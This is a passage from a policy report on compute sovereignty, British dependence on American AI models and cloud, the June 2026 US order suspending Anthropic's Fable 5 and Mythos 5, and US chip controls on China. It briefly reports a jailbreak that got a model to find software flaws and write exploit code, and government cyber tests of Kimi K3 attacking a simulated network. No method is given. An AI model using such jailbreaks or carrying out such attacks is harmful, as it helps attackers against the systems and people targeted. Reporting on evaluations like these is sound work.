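The most basic objection is that compute is mainly a commercial input, like steel or office space. Companies treat it as one. Shehadi reported that OpenAI shelved plans for a British data centre in April 2026 because of high energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. The new American export rules on remote access also exempt systems that only recommend products or content, so officials evidently accept that some uses of advanced chips pose little threat. Even Maven's busiest day during the Iran war probably needed less than a thousandth of the world's AI compute, not counting model training.

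The objection is largely right about how people use compute today. But chips that run an online shop can be used to plan air strikes the same day, and steel is also a mostly commercial product that armies cannot do without. The objection is more persuasive against treating every data centre as strategic than against treating some that way. A separate dispute is whether compute is a good measure of how dangerous a model is, or of how much a rival can do with it.

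Critics add that the word "strategic" hides what data centres cost the people who live near them. The best figures come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions up to three years in advance to pay power stations for promising to be available. According to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026), the market's independent monitor put the cost of the 2027–28 auction at about $16.4 billion. When the monitor modelled the auction without existing and forecast data centres, the bill was $6.5 billion lower. The difference is roughly $97 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

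About $6.2 billion of the difference came from forecast demand, not from data centres already running. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to connect the same project, so some of this demand may never arrive, and customers could pay to prepare for it anyway. The monitor's model is limited because it held electricity supply largely fixed and because a price cap and floor distorted the comparison. Sofi cautions that the model does not show that data centres alone caused the high price. Still, it measures a cost in dollars, which most arguments about framing do not.

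Davies and Vipra report that data centres used 21% of Ireland's electricity in 2023, which is a heavy load for any grid. They also compare Microsoft's annual water use, 7.8 million cubic metres, with the volume of Loch Ness, but the loch holds 7.4 billion cubic metres, about a thousand times as much. Water use can be a serious problem in a dry area, but a company's worldwide total is weak evidence of a problem in any particular place.

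These costs are real, but it is harder to show that strategic language conceals them. In April 2026 Trump formally found that the constrained grid was a growing threat to national defence. Less than three months later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York still stopped new hyperscale data centres for a year, so that residents would not pay for infrastructure that large users might never need. In September Scotland paused 24 projects. Britain's draft planning policy is better evidence for the critics, because its "presumption of consent" would reduce the weight ministers give to local harms. But British planning law already lets ministers decide on other nationally important projects, so security language cannot be the only reason.

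People who want more data centres increasingly see local opposition as a strategic problem. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) urges policymakers and technology leaders to win public support for the infrastructure. Officials have also offered measures on energy costs. In March 2026, large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to supply or buy their own power and pay for the infrastructure they need. Britain's Data Centre Covenant includes tests on energy costs and benefits for local people.

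The American pledge will be hard to enforce. Federal regulators and grid operators oversee the wholesale market, while states mostly oversee household bills. Sofi notes that no institution has authority over both, so the federal bodies and the states can each deal with their own part without settling who carries the remaining risk.

The security case also contains a conflict over electricity, which both data centres and wartime industry need. The PJM region has half of America's aluminium capacity and 55% of its titanium capacity, and would need much more electricity to make munitions in a major war. Companies also plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. If the grid cannot supply both, operators will need a basis for choosing between data centres and aluminium smelters, and calling compute strategic does not provide one.

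## Whether a country can rely on computing power and models an ally controls

Britain rents much of its computing power and gets most of its best AI models from American companies. This works well as long as the companies want to sell and the American government lets them. The case for resilience rests on the assumption that this arrangement could fail even between close allies, and part of it did fail for 19 days in June 2026.

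### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of partner organisations at around 50.

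Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, this applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States. There was no exception for allies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

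The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, says the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials apparently feared that hostile users could gain abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners. An early report, The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, pointed instead to a jailbreak that somebody had published on X on 10 June.

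Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was trivial. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything. The company also objected to the procedure. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to use a transparent process set out in law.

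Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) adds that the company had advertised the dangers of such models, which fits poorly with the claim that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. But more than 80 cybersecurity leaders at other companies also asked the government to drop the restrictions.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more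 than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing it only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The Starmer government reportedly spent the first weekend asking the White House for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Ministers did not confirm this in public. In the House of Lords on 16 June, the minister said only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

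When asked about dependence on American companies, the minister cited £1.6 billion of spending on British AI and repeated Kendall's argument that sovereignty means building technologies nobody else can do without. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI, proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to raise the idea with the department.

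She also pointed out that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. That early access had given Britain useful warning of the risks, but no say in what happened next. Fable 5 returned when Anthropic had satisfied American officials.

### How far the June episode can be generalised

British data centres kept working in June, and cloud customers who had been using Fable 5 could run a different model on the same machines that evening. The episode is therefore good evidence about dependence on a model, but it did not test dependence on a cloud company or a chip supplier.

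American users lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Americans would have kept both models and British users would have lost them. A developer that builds such checks to protect its American customers from a future order will make it easier to cut off foreigners alone.

The harm was also limited because the models were so new. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built around Fable 5. But it had been available for only three days, so few can have relied on it for anything important, and most could go back to Anthropic's previous model. Losing a model that a hospital had used for a year, with no older version to fall back on, would do much more harm.

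The way the directive was issued is more worrying than the damage it did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every allied user with one letter, without review by any other agency.

The directive's legal basis was questionable. The department relied partly on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement. The department had also never treated access to a running model as an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled.

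Legal doubts are little help to a user in the short run, because Anthropic complied within hours and lawsuits usually take months. The US government also still has the power. The Trump administration had abandoned Biden's export control on model weights in May 2025, but the June letter relied on older export laws that remain in force.

Mishcon de Reya adds that another cut-off could result from an American domestic dispute. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military use of its models, and some people suspected that the directive was part of that dispute. Whether or not they were right, Britain had done nothing to cause the directive. Good relations with Washington protect Britain against deliberate pressure, but much less against the side effects of disputes within the United States.

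### One hospital and four points of control

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu divide control over a country's compute into three levels: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. A country may have more control at one level than at another. Britain has many data centres, for example, but the largest cloud companies in them are American, and so are most of the chips. The June directive adds a fourth level, control of the model.

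Suppose a hospital in Leeds uses AI to read scans and move urgent cases to the top of the list. The system uses an American model and runs on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre near London.

British law governs an American company's data centre near London, and ministers could use emergency powers there. American officials cannot walk in and seize the machines. A hospital using the site is therefore better placed than one using a data centre in Virginia, but the site may still depend on systems elsewhere. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British services including Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Before relying on the site near London, the hospital should ask whether staff there could keep it running without contact with the company's American systems.

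When an American company owns a data centre in Britain, the American government has authority over the company, though not over the building. The president can use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies to deal with a named person or organisation. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Donald Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

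Sanctions on an NHS hospital are hard to imagine. A wider order against British customers would cost American cloud companies a great deal of money and give every other ally a reason to stop using them. But if either happened, the hospital would lose the cloud computers it uses as well as the model, and moving patient records and software to another provider could take months.

If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, the ones already in the data centre near London would keep working, so the hospital would have years to adapt. Nvidia has publicly denied that its chips contain a remote off switch. The data centre could not expand, though, and would have trouble replacing broken parts.

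The hospital normally sends its scans to a model that the developer or the cloud company runs. It has no copy of its own, so access can end within hours, as it did in June. If the hospital kept a copy of an open-weight model, nobody abroad could withdraw it. The hospital would have to test that model on its own scans beforehand, because missing tumours is worse than taking longer to read the scans.

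The hospital's exposure therefore depends on the combination it chooses:

| What the hospital uses in Britain | If Washington orders the developer to withdraw the model | If Washington orders American cloud companies to stop | If Washington stops chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model, American cloud | Service stops | Service stops | Service continues, but cannot easily grow |
| Open-weight model, American cloud | Service continues | Service stops | Service continues, but cannot easily grow |
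| American closed model on British-owned machines | Service probably stops, because the hospital loses its licence | Service continues | Service continues, but cannot easily grow |
| Stored open-weight model on British-owned machines | Service continues | Service continues | Service continues, but cannot easily grow |

The second row is the cheapest improvement on the first. The hospital stays with its cloud company but keeps a tested open-weight model ready, which would have been enough in June. Moving to British-owned machines would cost much more and protect against a less likely event. It also wouldn't help if an American developer withdrew a model the hospital was still renting. Neither change would help in a local power cut unless the hospital also had a second site.

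### What the CLOUD Act does

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which Congress passed in 2018, often comes up in British debates about American cloud companies. It concerns access to data, and the American government cannot use it to make a company switch off a service.

The Act settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that it did not cover data stored abroad. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever it stores them, if investigators have valid legal authority. To get the contents of stored files or messages, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. Different laws govern foreign intelligence surveillance.

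If an American company held the Leeds hospital's records in a data centre near London, an American prosecutor with a warrant could demand them from the company. The prosecutor would have to connect the records to a criminal investigation, so the Act does not give prosecutors bulk access to NHS records. Storing the data in Britain does not change the company's duty to comply. Choosing a British company might not prevent such a demand, since a British provider that does enough business in the United States can also come under American jurisdiction.

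Britain's agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act has been in force since October 2022. It lets a provider ask an American court to cancel or narrow a US demand for data if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if handing over the data could break British law. The court then weighs the two countries' interests. The agreement also lets British police go directly to American companies for evidence, and Britain has used it far more than the United States has.

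Encryption gives the hospital some protection. The Act does not require a company to be able to decrypt its customers' data, so if the hospital alone holds the keys, the company can hand over only encrypted files. But an AI system usually needs unencrypted data, at least while it is reading a scan.

The Act therefore raises concerns about confidentiality. The American laws relevant to continuity of service are those on sanctions and export controls.

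### What a dependent state can realistically own

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey draw lessons from the June directive. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers will have such models too. They then ask how much of the technology a state without a leading developer could control for itself.

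Cost and power demand rule out training models at the pace of the leaders. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that could just afford one in 2026 would need about 12 times as much money in 2028. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, whereas the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Better methods let a country catch up at low cost, but only with last year's best model.

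They think four other forms of sovereignty are achievable. The first three columns below follow their estimates, which are only orders of magnitude. The last column adds what each form would leave exposed.

| Form of control | What the state gets | Rough cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Its own machines, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Supply of new chips, and access to the newest closed models |
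| Data and governance | Authority over sensitive data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest | The supplier can still withdraw |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to its own languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Somebody else must release the original model |
| Testing and skills | People who can judge, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Developers can refuse to submit models for testing |

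The estimate for inference looks plausible. The largest open-weight model discussed has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of an H100 and its share of a data centre at $45,000, so 64 chips would cost about $2.9 million. A $100 million budget would pay for roughly 35 groups of this size, before electricity and staff. That might cover many urgent public services, though nobody has published a count of the queries those services would send in a crisis. Newer chips would each cost more and perform more computation.

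Woodward and Rogoyski stress that a government should store the model's weights itself and have enough machines to run them. A hosted copy of an open-weight model is easy to obtain, but the host can cut off access. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, keep an open-weight model in reserve and regularly practise switching to it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson from the June episode, saying in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

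National data centres reduce a country's dependence on an ally less than they seem to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index of sovereign AI projects worldwide. About 70% of the projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly shifts its dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

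Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls on models can do harm for months or years even if they eventually fail. They are answering one of three objections, that such controls are futile because open-weight models spread freely and American restrictions on encryption software collapsed in the 1990s. Their argument is convincing for cyber defence, where a bank with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. It is less convincing for the Leeds hospital, where scans do not become harder to read when someone else gets a better model. Most public services are probably more like the hospital than the bank, which makes stored open-weight models a better fallback than a cyber specialist might think.

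Others expect AI's hacking abilities to level off, which would keep older models useful for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome this, but point out that the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack in early 2026 as 18 months earlier. Nothing since August suggests that progress has stopped.

The third objection is that June 2026 was an aberration. They answer that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked once. Some evidence supports this. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Anthropic also promised to give American agencies earlier access to its most capable models before release. Such arrangements may prevent another sudden recall, but they give Washington more influence over who gets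 a new model and when.

Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single case. They conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". Britain can pay for machines, testers and adapted models, but only an agreement with the United States could secure continued access to the best American models.

### What Britain and the United States have agreed

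The main agreement is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power, and both sides agreed to work together on research, standards and infrastructure. It is a memorandum of understanding, so it creates no legal obligations. The governments also made its operation depend on progress with a wider trade deal.

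That condition mattered soon afterwards, in December 2025, when the United States suspended the technology deal because it was unhappy with the trade talks. Its complaints included British food standards and the tax on digital services. No company lost access to a model or a data centre, but American negotiators had shown that they would withhold cooperation on technology to win unrelated concessions. This was one of the risks Kendall and her advisers had in mind.

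A newer agreement is mainly about defence. On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). A Ministry of Defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office will develop systems that work together and help protect critical infrastructure. The announcement does not commit either country to keep supplying the other with models or compute. Joint projects may still help protect that supply indirectly, since the Pentagon would not want to cut off a partner whose systems its own forces used.

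dpa-AFX's *British, US Fusion Supercomputers To Be Linked Across Atlantic* (2026) reports that fusion laboratories in Oxfordshire and New Jersey signed a declaration of intent in September to explore linking their AI supercomputers. Researchers could then train the same models on results from both laboratories. Each country would keep its own machine, which makes the relationship more balanced than renting. But the plan is for fusion research and would not provide computing power to a hospital in an emergency.

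British safety testers' access to models also proved fragile, though British ministers praise it more often than any other part of the relationship. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although American testers had it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

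At the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham called for global principles to secure "the transparency and access we need". His office said that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models (Otago Daily Times, *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get either company's next models. LBC reported in October that British access had returned after Narayan lobbied the White House.

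None of these texts obliges the United States to continue supplying Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such a text include published criteria for restricting a model, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends. One partial precedent is the security of supply arrangement between Britain and the United States, under which each can ask the other to give its defence orders priority. However, that arrangement is non-binding and was not designed for hospitals or commercial AI.

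American arms export rules offer a firmer precedent. Since September 2024 they have included an exemption that lets approved British and Australian organisations receive most defence technology without individual licences. The Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for AI models, with a list of British hospitals, banks and power companies that would keep access during a restriction. Developers would then know in advance whom they could keep serving, and would not have to cut everyone off while they worked it out. A later administration could withdraw the exemption, but it would have to change a published rule to do so, which makes an accidental cut-off less likely.

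Even a good agreement might not be enough for a cautious government. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis after that. European governments were American allies but still paid for their own system, Galileo. The comparison supports having a fallback, but the costs differ. Europe could buy independence in navigation because a satellite works for years and does not have to keep up with a rival that improves every few months. Britain cannot buy independence in frontier AI in the same way.

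### The data centre OpenAI paused

A company can withdraw without any order from its government. In September 2025, alongside the technology deal, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. The plan was to use up to 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later, which would be nearly six times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. One of the sites was in the North East AI Growth Zone. OpenAI presented the project as a way to run its models in Britain for users who needed their data and computing to stay under British jurisdiction.

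OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 because it decided that British energy costs and copyright law made the investment not worth the money. Neither government had told it to stop, and any investor is free to make the same kind of decision.

The pause did less immediate harm than the June directive, because no hospital was using the machines and nobody's service stopped, but its effect on British capacity could last longer. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, whereas a data centre that misses its construction date may be years late and leave the government short of capacity it had counted on. Finishing Stargate UK would have put the machines in Britain, but the country would still have depended on OpenAI for the model.

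British ministers have more influence over a company's decision to withdraw than over an American export order. They can lower energy costs, settle the copyright rules, or make public help such as a reserved grid connection conditional on a construction deadline. If the developer missed the deadline, the connection could go to another company. Britain would still be waiting for a data centre, but the new developer would not have to join the back of the queue for power.

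## Whether restricting rivals' access to compute brings security

American controls on compute mainly target China, though British users were not the target of the June 2026 order. The security case for the controls depends on whether they leave Chinese developers weaker than they would otherwise be, and the United States safer as a result.

Officials seldom say what result would count as success. BIS (2026) presented the November rule on renting chips abroad as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, but that reason does not explain what those restrictions achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes "mixed signals" about the goal in January, when the government reopened H200 sales to China while interest in restricting remote access grew in Congress.

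The American case has at least three aims, and each needs its own measure. The controls can achieve any of them even if Chinese AI keeps improving. If the aim is to slow a rival's training, the controls succeed when the best Chinese models arrive later than they would have without the controls. If the aim is to limit how widely China can run AI, they succeed when Chinese companies and agencies have to turn away users or pay more for each task. Success is harder to measure for the third aim, gaining time, because the value of a delay depends on what the United States and its allies do with it, such as repairing software before a hostile state has a model that can find the flaws.

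### How much compute the controls keep out

The evidence is strongest on hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, also estimated 4% for 2026, though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

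The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source. About 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make. Another 430,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or smuggled in during 2025. Chinese HBM supplies only about 240,000, and further smuggling supplies the remaining 80,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

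Huawei apparently designed one version of its flagship chip around worse memory because it could not get enough of the better kind. This is the clearest sign of a control working as intended, because it shows both the shortage and its effect on the chip's design.

The shortage should ease eventually. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors by 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Both forecasts can be right, because China could make nearly all the chips it uses and still have far fewer than it wants.

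Chinese developers have not had to depend on Huawei, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell.

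The two methods gave estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to be reassuring. But the detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations. Customs records offer some support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

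Renting was at least as important as smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to train their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which they used remotely. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that remote access, which was legal, supplied nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling a further fifth. On that estimate, until November 2026 Chinese developers got more than two-fifths of their compute by avoiding the controls.

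Chinese companies could avoid so much of the chip controls that China's progress up to now does not prove the controls are useless. For the same reason, it is hard to argue that the controls have greatly delayed AI training in China.

The November rule could matter more than any earlier restriction. IFP had expected the capacity that Chinese companies could rent abroad to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. That is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. How much of that capacity the rule removes depends on enforcement. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, though insiders told the paper that clusters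 large enough for training would be hard to find this way.

### What Chinese developers say and do

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Their companies' actions support this. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released its Kimi K3 model in July, and apologised in October for limiting use of an updated version. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it wanted the machines for training.

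A company turning away paying customers is good evidence that China cannot run AI as widely as it would like. But the shortage affects some companies less than others. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the effect on firms that build applications had been minimal, since few of them train their own models.

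The controls do not explain all of China's chip shortage. CNAS (2026) noted in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips either. Beijing has also made the shortage worse by withholding approval for the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Most statements since the November rule are forecasts. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Eddie Wu of Alibaba said his company might scale back its data centre plans. Both were speaking to investors, who may forgive a delay more readily if the US government caused it.

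VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next flagship of the Chinese developer Zhipu, had missed its expected November release and might slip into 2027. Reuters published the report on 26 November, one week after the rule took effect. A flagship model takes far longer than a week to train, so something else probably caused the delay up to that point.

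### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI developers have been only about six months behind their American counterparts, even though the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Egan reports a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. On that trend, a sevenfold disadvantage would put China almost two years behind if compute decided everything.

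In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. These results cover only cyber ability, and the institute warns that they do not show whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

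Rented and smuggled chips explain some of the gap between the predicted and actual lag. National totals are also a poor predictor of the compute used in any single training run, because American companies divide theirs among many competing models and millions of customers. Another likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

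When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, testers could compare the two countries' models directly. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores its progress towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

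The testers also gave K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 25% would score one or none out of ten in about a quarter of such tests, so K3 may be better at this attack than it looked. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for no successes out of 41. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison overstates what those models would do for ordinary customers, who get them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

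The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. K3's one success therefore shows that it can take over small, weakly protected systems, but does not show that it could break into a well-defended bank. Many real organisations are small and weakly protected, however, and nobody can now withdraw the model because Moonshot later released its weights, as TechInformed reported.

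The assessment supports the claim that the United States leads in an ability with obvious military value. It is less reassuring about the controls, because a company working under them built this model and then gave it away. The model is also cheap to run. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 cost three times as much, ten attempts would still cost less than $1,400, so a national shortage of chips would not stop an attacker who needed only one success.

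### Do dangerous uses need much compute?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the American controls rest on the mistaken premise that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it. They say that some of the most useful military systems need very little compute.

A limit on frontier chips would not prevent some military and other potentially harmful uses of AI. Ukraine's military, for example, uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which has roughly a fourteenth of an H200's computing power. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train software to spot radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also shown that a drug discovery system can be used to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

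Gupta and Reddie also think the controls are unstable because nobody has defined the harm they are meant to prevent. Without a definition, thresholds are easy to bargain over. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, his officials did not have to show that any particular danger had lessened. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what a system can do and how people intend to use it. Under their proposal, government testers would continuously measure dangerous abilities on both ordinary and top-end hardware, and BIS would change its thresholds when the results changed.

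K3 supports part of their argument. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁶ that Biden's 2023 order on AI used as a reporting threshold. A reporting rule with that threshold would not have covered K3. The estimate is rough because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on. The total is low mainly because K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

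The best reply is that small systems do narrow jobs. Software that recognises a destroyer cannot find flaws in a browser, plan a supply route or help design its own successor, while a single large model can do all three to some degree. The Hudson Institute, like Egan, bases its case for controls on the advantages of scale. Gupta and Reddie themselves list cyberattack among the dangers, and the leading American models were well ahead of K3 in that area.

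Using AI widely also takes compute, but an army may need less of it than the reply implies. Even on a cautious estimate, the Pentagon's Maven system would have needed only about 13 megawatts on its busiest day of the Iran war. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. The centre's chips are less efficient, but a government that gave its armed forces priority at such a site could probably run a system like Maven. Companies, researchers and the public would then face the shortage.

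Gupta and Reddie accept that compute has some relevance, so the disagreement is narrower than their title implies. Chip controls do little about drones, one-off cyberattacks or the most urgent military work. They are more likely to slow the development of general models and the spread of AI through the Chinese economy. Whether that counts as security depends on how much of a country's power one expects to come from its economy.

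### What the controls cost

The most direct cost of the restrictions is lost sales in China. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by one analyst's estimate, and has since stopped shipping even the H200s it had licences to sell. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed. Still, American rules have given Huawei customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia.

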